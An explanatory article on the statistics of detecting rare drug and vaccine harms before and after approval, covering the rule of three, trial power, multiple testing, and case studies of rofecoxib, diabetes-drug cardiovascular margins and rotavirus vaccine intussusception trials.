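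Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines that the EU approved from 2011 to 2023. They included healthy volunteers and anyone who had received at least one dose. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, had done the same for 200 medicines approved from 2000 to 2010. The table converts the medians from both studies into upper limits on the harm rate. Its last column shows how likely a group of that size is to include at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000.

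| | People exposed | Upper limit if none is harmed | Chance of at least one case at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease medicines, 2000–2010 | 438 | 1 in 146 | 4% |
| Rare-disease medicines, 2011–2023 | 333 | 1 in 110 | 3% |
| Standard medicines, 2000–2010 | 1,708 | 1 in 570 | 16% |
| Standard medicines, 2011–2023 | 1,787 | 1 in 600 | 16% |
| Vaccines, 2011–2023 | 9,772 | 1 in 3,260 | 62% |
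| ICH E1 guideline | 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 14% |

For standard medicines, the median number of people who had taken the drug has changed little since the late 1980s, when it was 1,480 for successful UK applications. But the overall EU median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards, partly because rare-disease drugs rose from about 20% of approvals in the earlier period to 35% in the later one. Bouwman and colleagues also point to faster approval routes and to treatments that target narrow groups of patients. For about half of the 498 medicines, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug, so even a record with no cases of a harm could not exclude a rate of 1 in 333.

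Whether that is too few depends on the disease and how many people will take the drug. A limit of 1 in 110 may be tolerable for a drug that a few thousand people need to stay alive. Vaccine trials need many more people because vaccines are given to healthy people, sometimes millions of them. E1 calls for more people when the benefit is small or when similar drugs have caused a particular serious harm, and accepts fewer when few patients have the disease.

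Suppose that the median standard medicine, which 1,787 people take before approval, kills 1 in 10,000 people who take it. The expected number of deaths from the drug before approval is 0.18. The chance of seeing at least one is about 16%, and the chance of seeing two or more is 1.4%. The company will therefore most likely apply for approval without having seen a death from the drug, even if nobody has made a mistake. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will die from it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death before approval, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people, nearly 17 times the median.

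If the company does see one death, investigators still have to decide whether the drug caused it, usually by comparing people who took the drug with people who did not.

The rule also affects the frequencies listed on drug labels. When doctors report a reaction after approval that never occurred in trials, the European Commission's guideline on product information allows a company to estimate its frequency as 3 divided by the number of people in all the relevant studies. With 3,600 people, the limit is 1 in 1,200, and the label lists the reaction as "rare", meaning between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With 1,787 people, the reaction would be listed as "uncommon", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, even if the real rate were one in a million. The listed frequency is then a worst case, and a reader who takes it as an estimate will overrate the danger.

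### Late harms need time as well as numbers

Trials of Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, included 1,165 people who used it, none for more than three days. The EU approved it in 2012, and it left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher rate of skin cancer. With no cases among 1,165 users, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 388, but that limit is meaningless for a cancer that takes months or years to appear, because n should include only people whom investigators followed for long enough to see the cancer. This is why the European Commission counts only studies whose follow-up could have detected the reaction.

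Researchers often measure exposure in person-years, the number of people multiplied by the time each spent on the drug. If 1,787 people take a drug for three months each, that makes 447 person-years, and with no cases the upper limit is 3/447, or 1 in 149 per year of use. In a guideline, the EU's drug regulator, then called the EMEA (2005), cautioned that such figures are valid only if the risk stays nearly constant over time. Following 447 people for a full year also gives 447 person-years, but only the year-long follow-up could reveal a harm that takes ten months to develop. The EMEA asked companies to state which frequencies their database was large enough to detect, and to discuss separately whether it covered a long enough period to detect harms such as cancer.

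For delayed harms, E1 recommends smaller groups that stay on the drug longer. Usually 300 to 600 people should take it for six months, enough to study delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients, and 100 people should take it for a year. E1 explains the choice of 100. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the rate over one year is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. Duijnhoven and Bouwman both wrote that E1 gives no reasons for these numbers, which is therefore not quite right, but for the total of 1,500 it offers only general considerations, such as past experience and practicality.

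A one-year limit of 3% is very weak for a drug that people may take for decades. E1's drafters accepted it partly because the available evidence suggested that most adverse events first appear within a few months. They acknowledged that this evidence was incomplete and asked for more people and longer studies where animal tests or related drugs pointed to late harms. The guideline is still in effect in Europe, according to EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

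Companies do not always reach even these numbers. By Bouwman and colleagues' count, the share of standard long-term medicines that fell short of the six-month target rose from 20% in the earlier study to 46%. Most of that increase comes from missing data. Of the 71 medicines they counted as falling short, 57 had no usable six-month figure, often because the assessment reports gave only person-years. Among medicines with a figure, the share with fewer than 300 people on the drug for six months rose only from 8% in the earlier study to 14%. Still, it is not reassuring that a regulator's public report so often leaves out how many people took a long-term drug for six months.

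*Guidance on the Early Access to Medicines Scheme full risk management plan* is the UK regulator MHRA's template for companies that want to supply a medicine before approval. Its standard wording is that the trials are unlikely to detect rare reactions, reactions that take a long time to appear, or those caused by prolonged or cumulative exposure. A company that thinks its trials can detect such reactions has to explain why.

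Duijnhoven and colleagues proposed that 1,000 to 1,500 people should take a long-term drug for an extended period before approval, instead of E1's few hundred. If 1,500 people took the drug for a year with no serious adverse events, the one-year limit would fall from 3% to 0.2%. Most companies would have to run larger or longer trials, since 49 of the 84 long-term medicines in the sample had fewer than 1,000 people on treatment for a year. Duijnhoven and colleagues also acknowledged that patients and doctors wanted new drugs sooner. But a one-year study of any size would miss a harm that takes five years to develop.

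## Separating a drug's harm from illness that would have happened anyway

The rule of three applies when nobody in a trial suffers the harm, but people get many illnesses whether or not they take a drug. If 4,000 people aged around 60 take a new painkiller for a year, about ten will have a heart attack even if the drug is harmless. To detect any extra heart attacks caused by the drug, investigators have to judge whether the difference between the drug group and a comparison group is larger than chance would produce.

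### How many people it takes to detect a rise

Call the background rate p₁ and the harm rate with the drug p₂. If the two groups are the same size, each needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the trial needs about a third more people. The terms in square brackets reflect how much the two groups' rates vary by chance, and p₂ − p₁ is the excess risk the investigators want to detect.

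Suppose a drug doubles the rate of an illness from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the two-sided 5% significance level, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 in all. If the drug doubles a rate of 1 in 10,000, each group needs about 235,000. Either trial would produce about 70 cases, 47 with the drug and 23 or 24 without it. Detecting a doubling takes roughly that many cases however rare the harm is, so a rarer harm requires a larger trial.

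A harm that almost never occurs without the drug is much easier to find. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, give the example of a reaction that only the drug can cause, in 1 person in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 people are enough for a 95% chance of at least one case, though the excess risk is the same as in the trial that needed 47,000 people. One case does not prove that the drug caused it, but if the reaction otherwise affects one person in a million, the chance of an unrelated case among 3,000 people is 0.3%.

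The table gives the numbers needed for 80% power at several background rates.

| Background rate | Rate with the drug | Extra cases per million people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 100 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 in 100 | 1,000 | 163,000 |
| 5 in 100 | 5.1 in 100 | 1,000 | 753,000 |

An excess of 1,000 cases per million people is harder to detect when the illness is more common, because the number of cases that would have happened anyway varies more by chance.

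### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug has no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its P value is below 5%. A difference that is not significant may mean that the drug is harmless, or that the trial was too small to show the harm.

Suppose 1,000 people take a migraine drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and the drug doubles the rate of a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000 without it. On average, there will be two cases with the drug and one with the placebo. The difference would be statistically significant only if the split were something like six to none, which would happen in fewer than 1% of such trials. The rest would end with "no significant difference", even though the drug would cause 1,000 extra cases among a million users.

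This mistake is common in leading journals. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 184 drug trial reports from four such journals, and 47% gave P values for adverse events although the trials generally lacked the power for such tests. In one trial of 171 patients, 16.7% of those on clopidogrel, which prevents clots, had an adverse event, against 21.8% on placebo. The investigators reported no significant increase. The test had only 13% power to detect a difference of that size, and the confidence interval ran from 17 percentage points fewer events with the drug to 6.6 points more, so the data were compatible with 66 extra people per 1,000 having an adverse event.

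In *Scientists Rise up against Statistical Significance*, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, backed by more than 800 signatories, urged researchers never to conclude that there is no difference just because a P value is above 0.05. The upper limit of the confidence interval is more useful for judging safety, because it shows how large an increase in harm the trial has not ruled out.

### Testing hundreds of adverse events

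A trial's designers choose one main measure of benefit in advance, but they can't list every harm that might occur. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* (de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single trial can record several hundred kinds of adverse event that nobody specified beforehand. If the drug does nothing and investigators test 300 of them at the 5% level, they can expect up to 15 significant differences, about half of which will make the drug look harmful.

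The cholesterol drug ezetimibe probably caused a false alarm about cancer. In a trial called SEAS, cancer occurred in 105 of 944 patients assigned to ezetimibe plus simvastatin and 70 of 929 assigned to placebo (P = 0.01), according to Primary Care Notebook. Researchers then examined two larger trials that were still running and found no similar excess, though according to a 2008 NEJM summary the data were still insufficient to rule out a risk. When one of the larger trials, IMPROVE-IT, ended, it had followed about 18,000 patients for a median of six years, and 10.2% of patients in each group had developed cancer.

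Investigators who run many tests without correcting for them get many false alarms. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 300 tests, a P value must be below about 0.00017 to count. This makes real harms easier to miss. A trial with 23,500 people per group, which had an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 1 in 1,000 risk, has only about a 17% chance after the correction.

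*Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* (Mehrotra and Heyse, 2004) proposed a compromise that controls the expected share of false alarms among the events investigators flag, which is less strict than trying to avoid even one. De Abreu Nunes and colleagues found 18 methods that use groupings of related events. If heart attacks, angina and strokes all rise somewhat in people taking a drug, each increase makes the others more credible. These methods can identify harms that deserve a closer look, but they do not replace a trial large enough to measure a particular harm. In practice, only three of the reports reviewed by Phillips and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, still called the analysis of harms "rudimentary".

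### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Older drugs of its type, such as naproxen and ibuprofen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause ulcers and bleeding in the gut. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2, so Merck expected it to cause fewer of these problems.

COX-1 also produces thromboxane, which makes platelets clump together, and COX-2 is the main source of prostacyclin, which prevents clumping and widens blood vessels. A drug that blocks only COX-2 might therefore make clots more likely. Researchers worried about this before they had any clinical data, according to the review *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*.

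Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, reported the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or twice the highest dose of rofecoxib approved for long-term use. Over a median of nine months, 56 people on rofecoxib had an ulcer, bleed or similar event in the upper gut, against 121 on naproxen. However, 0.4% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a lower rate with naproxen. They had foreseen that clotting might differ between the drugs, but independent committees reviewed the cases only for a later pooled analysis, and the trial's design did not include a separate analysis of these events.

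The published figures also left out three heart attacks, all in people taking rofecoxib. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the journal that had published the trial, gave the full count as 20 with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, a relative risk of 5.0 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20). They cited a memorandum showing that at least two of the trial's authors had known about the missing cases four and a half months before publication. The trial's authors replied in 2006 that the cases had come after a cut-off date set in advance.

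Even with the full count, rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks, naproxen might have prevented them, or chance might have produced the gap. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not separate these possibilities. If both drugs carried the same risk, a split as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur in only about 1 trial in 650, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For naproxen to explain the whole gap, it would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Aspirin, a proven treatment, prevented only about a fifth of deaths in ISIS-2, though in a different group of patients. It was reasonable in 2000 to think that naproxen accounted for part of the gap, but not to conclude that rofecoxib was safe.

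The heart attack result had a P value of about 0.0015, so it would not have been statistically significant after a correction for 300 tests. But researchers already had reason to suspect clotting, so they could have specified heart attacks as a main safety outcome before the trial and tested them separately.

Only 4% of the patients had a history of heart or artery disease that made them candidates for preventive aspirin, which they were not taking. Bombardier and colleagues reported no significant difference in heart attacks among the other patients. With the missing cases included, those patients had 12 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen. The difference is still not significant, but the relative risk is 3.0, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 12.8. As with other claims of "no significant difference", the result does not rule out a large increase in risk.

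Rofecoxib's benefit to the gut was smaller when only severe events are counted. Patients on rofecoxib had 21 fewer perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds than patients on naproxen (16 against 37), but they had 16 more heart attacks.

### The trial against placebo

Merck was also testing, in a trial called APPROVe, whether rofecoxib prevented polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the trial's heart and artery results. The trial randomly assigned 2,586 people who had had polyps removed to a standard 25 mg dose of rofecoxib or a placebo for three years. A committee that did not know who was taking rofecoxib reviewed possible clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes.

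| Confirmed clotting events | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 | 20 | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| After 18 months | 24 | 6 | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

The comparison was with a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the result. The trial stopped on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide the same day. Ten people died in each group.

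A pooled analysis of 23 earlier trials, with more than 28,000 patients followed for an average of about six months (14,000 patient-years in total), had found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or painkillers other than naproxen. APPROVe had far fewer patients but followed them for longer. Even so, if the true rates were the ones observed, a trial of its size would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the harm at the usual significance level. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol complained that researchers discovered the danger only "by happenstance", in a trial of bowel polyps.

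Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk from rofecoxib appeared only after 18 months. Their figures do not show that earlier use was safe, because the confidence interval for the first 18 months includes a doubling of risk. A 2006 correction to the paper withdrew the 18-month statement, after the P value for a test of whether the relative risk changed over time was corrected from 0.01 to 0.07. A meta-analysis of several trials had also challenged the claim. According to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, it found 52 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 12 in the comparison groups, and the relative risk did not change significantly with the length of the trial. A late effect is still possible, but patients who had taken rofecoxib for only a few months had no good reason to assume they had been safe.

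Researchers continued to follow APPROVe's participants for at least a year after treatment ended. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* reports a final count of 76 clotting events with rofecoxib and 46 with placebo. The placebo comparison settled the question of harm even though scientists still do not fully understand how COX-2 protects the heart and blood vessels, as the *Eicosanoids* review notes nearly 20 years after the first trials.

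### Why common illnesses matter more

In APPROVe, rofecoxib was associated with 0.72 extra clotting events per 100 people per year. At that rate, a million people taking it for a year would have about 7,200 extra events. If another drug caused a severe blistering skin reaction in 1 user in 10,000, a million users would have about 100 cases. Doctors would probably suspect that drug quickly, because they rarely see the reaction otherwise. Extra heart attacks are much harder to notice among the hundreds of thousands that happen every year.

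Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, estimated that rofecoxib caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States while it was on sale. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many people took the drug, for how long and at what background risk, so the true figure could lie outside that range. A drug with a much smaller relative risk could also harm many people. If a drug raises the yearly rate of an illness from 1% to 1.1%, a million users will have 1,000 extra cases each year. A one-year trial would need about 163,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

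### Setting a tolerable margin in advance

No trial can rule out every increase in risk, so a regulator can choose the largest increase it will tolerate, called a margin, and require companies to exclude anything larger. The developers of a rotavirus vaccine used such a margin for one bowel complication. A small trial of a harmful drug is likely to find no significant difference, which helps the company under an ordinary significance test. But a small trial counts against the company if it has to exclude a margin, because the confidence interval will be too wide.

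FDA adopted this approach for type 2 diabetes drugs after a 2007 meta-analysis raised concerns that rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, could cause heart attacks. Companies had usually tested these drugs on blood sugar, in trials lasting three to six months, but heart and artery disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two margins for the relative risk of events such as heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death:

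- Before approval, the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8.
- If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary.

The agency also said an estimated relative risk of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below 1.8. It asked companies to include patients at higher risk, such as older people and those with kidney problems, because they would have more events and resemble the people likely to take the drug.

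The number of events determines whether a harmless drug can meet a margin M. With equal groups and 90% power, the total needed is about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

A trial needs about 120 events to rule out a relative risk of 1.8 and about 610 to rule out 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 610 events take about 30,500 patient-years, or roughly 10,000 people followed for three years. A drug that passes a trial this large could still cause harm. At the same 2% background rate, a relative risk of 1.3 means 6 extra events per 1,000 patients per year, or 6,000 a year among a million patients.

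By 2020, FDA had found no increase in ischemic events (those caused by a blocked blood supply, such as most heart attacks and strokes) in any trial that companies ran under this rule, and some trials showed a reduction. In one trial of 7,020 patients, 3.7% of those taking empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, against 5.9% on placebo. But in another, with about 16,500 patients, 3.5% of those on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure, against 2.8% on placebo. Smaller trials focused on blood sugar would probably have missed both effects. In 2013, FDA lifted most of its restrictions on rosiglitazone itself after a re-examination of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks.

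In March 2020, FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) describes the new approach as looking beyond cardiovascular risk. The draft drops the fixed margins and asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in phase 3, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. It also sets minimum numbers of patients with kidney disease, with heart or artery disease, and over 65. Companies may still have to rule out a particular degree of risk if there is a specific concern, and requirements after approval are meant to depend on warning signs in the trials.

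The change is defensible, since several large trials without ischemic harm make that harm less likely in the next similar drug, but it gives up some protection. Suppose a company tests its drug for 4,000 patient-years, with a comparison group of the same size, and 1% of patients in each group have a cardiovascular event each year. The trial will have about 80 events, and even if they divide equally, the upper end of the confidence interval will be about 1.55. That would have met FDA's old margin for approval but not the 1.3 it used to require after approval. For a drug that works in a new way, the earlier trials offer less reassurance, and a modest increase in heart attacks could easily go unnoticed.

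## Sizing a trial to rule out one feared harm in rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children, and almost every child catches it by age five. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that it killed about 600,000 children a year worldwide, but only about 20 in the United States. That year Wyeth withdrew the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, because it occasionally caused a dangerous bowel obstruction. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline were developing other rotavirus vaccines and had to find out whether theirs caused it too. Each company ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, a size justified only by the need to check for this one harm.

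The obstruction, called intussusception, occurs when one segment of the bowel slides into the next, like the sections of a telescope. Without any vaccine, between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 US infants develop it before their first birthday. Doctors can usually unfold the bowel with an enema of air or fluid, or by surgery, but an untreated case can be fatal.

### What happened with RotaShield

FDA licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998 for doses at two, four and six months of age. In 27 trials of several candidate vaccines before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, against 1 of 4,633 control infants, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999). Only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*.

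The rate was 2.3 times as high among vaccinated infants. But there were only six cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.26 to 109. The vaccines could have prevented most cases or multiplied them a hundredfold. If RotaShield caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, which became the usual estimate, 7,000 infants would have had 0.7 extra cases on average, with about an even chance of none.

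People still disagree about whether these trials gave a warning. O'Ryan (2017), in *Rotavirus Vaccines*, writes that they "had hinted at the possibility" but were too small to demonstrate it. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, write that the trials showed no association. Both descriptions fit the same six cases, five of them in vaccinated infants. Three of those five fell ill within about a week of a dose, which looked suspicious, but all five had received their second or third dose, and later studies traced most of the harm to the first. The hint may therefore have been partly chance, but it led Wyeth to list intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and CDC's vaccine advisers to ask for monitoring.

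By 7 July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine reactions had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Wyeth estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June. At the background rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants per year, about 15 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose, and only 11 of the reported cases occurred in that period. But doctors report only some cases, so the true number was probably well above 11. Early data from California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, though neither had enough cases to be conclusive. On 16 July, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine.

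CDC's larger study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001), compared 429 infants with intussusception in 19 states with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high from 3 to 14 days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9) and 3.3 times as high after the second. These results implied one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Wyeth had withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999, and CDC's advisers had dropped their recommendation on 22 October. Later analyses lowered the estimate to one extra case for every 10,000 to 32,000 infants vaccinated.

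Some researchers doubted that RotaShield caused much harm. A study by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and AHRQ, a US health research agency, compared hospital admissions in ten states before and after the vaccine was introduced and found no increase in intussusception. About 28% of infants in those states had received the vaccine. If it caused one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, it would have added 2.8 cases per 100,000 infants to a background of around 50, a rise of about 6%. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide that, so the study is weak evidence against CDC's estimate.

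### Which infants to enroll, and for how long to watch them

Merck's vaccine, RotaTeq, was in phase 2 when RotaShield was linked to intussusception. Merck had some reasons for optimism, including animal data that suggested biological differences between the two vaccines and the lack of any clear link between natural rotavirus infection and intussusception. But nobody knew how RotaShield caused intussusception, so, as *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* explains, the makers of the next vaccines had to run very large trials to find out whether theirs were safer.

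Merck's Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST) began in January 2001 and lasted four years, with more than 500 sites in 11 countries. It randomly assigned half the infants to three doses of RotaTeq and half to a placebo. Heyse and colleagues, three of whom worked at Merck, explain each choice in the design.

Infants had to receive their first dose between 6 and 12 weeks of age, and the other two at intervals of 4 to 10 weeks. This schedule would protect them before the age at which rotavirus is most dangerous. It also made any increase in intussusception easier to detect, because the condition is less common in infants under four months (about 50 cases per 100,000 per year) than in slightly older ones. However, the trial provided little evidence about infants who got their first dose later.

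The investigators counted cases within 42 days of any dose, the usual period for vaccines that contain live virus. Most of RotaShield's cases had occurred within a week, but RotaTeq's virus multiplies much less in the gut, so any harm might have appeared later, when a one-week window would have missed it. Because a longer window also includes more cases unrelated to the vaccine, Merck planned a separate check of the first seven days.

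### How many cases would there be?

To plan the trial, Merck allowed 30 days of observation after each of the first two doses and 42 after the third, 102 days in total, because some countries gave the doses close together. For 60,000 infants, that comes to about 16,800 infant-years. If the vaccine were harmless, a rate of 50 cases per 100,000 infants per year would produce about eight cases in the trial, four in each group.

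A trial with eight cases of intussusception can rule out only a large increase in risk. Merck required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk to be no higher than 10, a much looser limit than the 1.3 and 1.8 that FDA later set for diabetes drugs. By the formula behind FDA's margins, excluding a relative risk of 10 takes about 8 events, and excluding a relative risk of 2 takes about 87. Merck would have needed more than 600,000 infants to get 87 cases.

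The criterion was stricter than it sounds, because the observed cases had to be split nearly evenly between the groups. With eight cases, four in each group would pass, with an upper confidence limit of 5.4 for the relative risk, but five in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group would fail, with a limit of 10.7. With 10 to 12 cases, the vaccine group could have at most twice as many as the placebo group.

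Still, the criterion would have been poor protection by itself, so Merck needed another safeguard. Over the 102 days, about 14 infants in 100,000 would have intussusception without a vaccine. A vaccine that raised that rate tenfold would cause about 126 extra cases per 100,000, or 1 in 800, which is more than ten times the usual estimate of RotaShield's risk.

### Stopping rules after every case

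That safeguard was a set of boundaries agreed before the trial. Whenever doctors reported a possible case, a committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine decided whether it met the definition of intussusception. For each confirmed case, an independent safety board learned the infant's group, added the case to a chart, and advised whether the trial should continue.

The chart had two boundaries. The 42-day boundary was crossed when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk rose above 1, a statistically significant increase. Six cases in vaccinated infants and none on placebo would have crossed it, as would eight in vaccinated infants and one on placebo. The 7-day boundary compared vaccinated infants' cases in the first week after a dose with placebo cases over the full 42 days, adjusting for the difference in time. Three vaccine cases would have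 crossed it if there was no more than one placebo case.

Trial designers usually correct for repeated testing, but Merck didn't, because it preferred a false alarm to exposing more infants to a harmful vaccine. The board could use its own judgment and was not bound to stop the trial when a boundary was crossed.

In May 2000, the FDA's outside vaccine advisers unanimously approved the design and both criteria. They also asked for a revised consent form so that parents would understand which harm the trial was designed to detect.

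### Enrollment in steps

REST had a group-sequential design, in which investigators analyze the results after each block of participants and use preset rules to decide whether to stop or enroll another block. Merck would enroll at least 60,000 infants. If the vaccine had not met the criterion by then, Merck would add 10,000 at a time, testing after each addition, until it did or enrollment reached 100,000.

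Running the trial in steps suits a rare harm because nobody can know beforehand how many cases will occur. A trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants, according to Heyse and colleagues. The steps let the trial of a safe vaccine finish sooner, but Merck could not know how long the trial would take or what it would cost, which made it harder to decide when to invest in factories.

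The vaccine did not meet the criterion at 60,000, so Merck enrolled another 10,000.

The design also depended on finding every case of intussusception. Staff called or visited each family on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose, then contacted them every six weeks for up to a year after the first dose. Parents got a description of the symptoms and a card to show doctors at other hospitals. Merck chose sites that could do this work and treat intussusception, even if they could not enroll many infants. Safety follow-up was complete for more than 99.9% of the infants. Losing even 1%, a low rate for most trials, would have left about 700 infants unaccounted for in a trial whose result rested on about ten cases.

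### What the simulations showed

The two safeguards interact, so there is no simple formula for the chance that a vaccine passes. Merck's statisticians instead simulated the trial, using 10,000 random sequences of cases for each level of risk they wanted to test.

| Vaccine in the simulation | Chance of stopping early for safety |
|---|---|
| No effect on intussusception | 6% |
| RotaShield's risk pattern, from CDC's case-control analysis | 85% |
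| RotaShield's risk pattern, from CDC's case-series analysis | 91% |
| Relative risk of 6 or more throughout the window | Almost certain |

A trial of a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of reaching the end and meeting the criterion. The chance of stopping early rose steeply as the relative risk increased from 2.5 to 6. Heyse and colleagues conclude that a trial like REST would probably have stopped RotaShield before it reached the market.

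That conclusion depends on how harmful RotaShield was. The simulations used relative risks from CDC's 2001 study, which estimated a larger excess than later studies did. If a vaccine caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, always within a week of a dose, a trial of 60,000 with 30,000 vaccinated would have three extra cases on average. A rough calculation with Merck's background rate gives only about a 50% chance that such a trial would cross the 7-day boundary. So REST would very probably have caught a vaccine with the risk estimated for RotaShield in 2001, but might well have missed one with a risk at the lower end of the later estimates.

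### The results of REST and the Rotarix trial

According to the trial's 2006 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, there were six cases of intussusception among infants who got RotaTeq and five among those who got the placebo within 42 days of a dose. The relative risk, adjusted for the repeated analyses, was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4), which met the trial's safety criterion.

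GlaxoSmithKline tested its vaccine, Rotarix, in a parallel trial of about 63,000 infants in 11 Latin American countries and Finland. Rotarix contains a single weakened human strain and takes two doses, while RotaTeq combines five strains from human and bovine viruses. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2019) gives comparable counts for the two vaccines.

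| | RotaTeq (REST) | Rotarix |
|---|---|---|
| Infants given vaccine / placebo | 34,644 / 34,630 | 31,673 / 31,552 |
| Cases within 31 days of a dose, vaccine / placebo | 3 / 2 | 6 / 7 |
| Cases within a year, vaccine / placebo | 12 / 15 | 9 / 16 |
| Excess per 10,000 infants within 31 days (95% confidence interval) | 0.29 (−0.98 to 1.55) | −0.32 (−2.56 to 1.91) |

These trials were not quite large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, although reviews often say they were. Both intervals in the last row include one extra case per 10,000. The timing of the cases is more reassuring than the totals. Lu and colleagues mention only three cases within seven days, all after a second dose. If the new vaccines had been as harmful as RotaShield, the 66,000 vaccinated infants in the two trials would have had six or seven extra cases, mostly in the two weeks after the first dose.

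### What the trials missed

Both vaccines do cause intussusception, though less often than RotaShield did. Researchers found this out after licensing, mostly by comparing its rate among vaccinated infants in the weeks just after a dose with its rate at other times. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) collects estimates from several countries. The Finnish figure comes from *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* (Leino, Ollgren and colleagues, 2016). The last column of the table converts each estimate into the number of extra cases expected among 35,000 vaccinated infants, about as many as received RotaTeq in REST.

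| Country | Vaccine | Extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated | Extra cases among 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Rotarix | 2.0 to 3.7 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brazil | Rotarix | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Australia | Both | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| United States | Rotarix | 5.3 to 7.3 | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| United States | RotaTeq | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Finland | RotaTeq | 1.0 | 0.4 |

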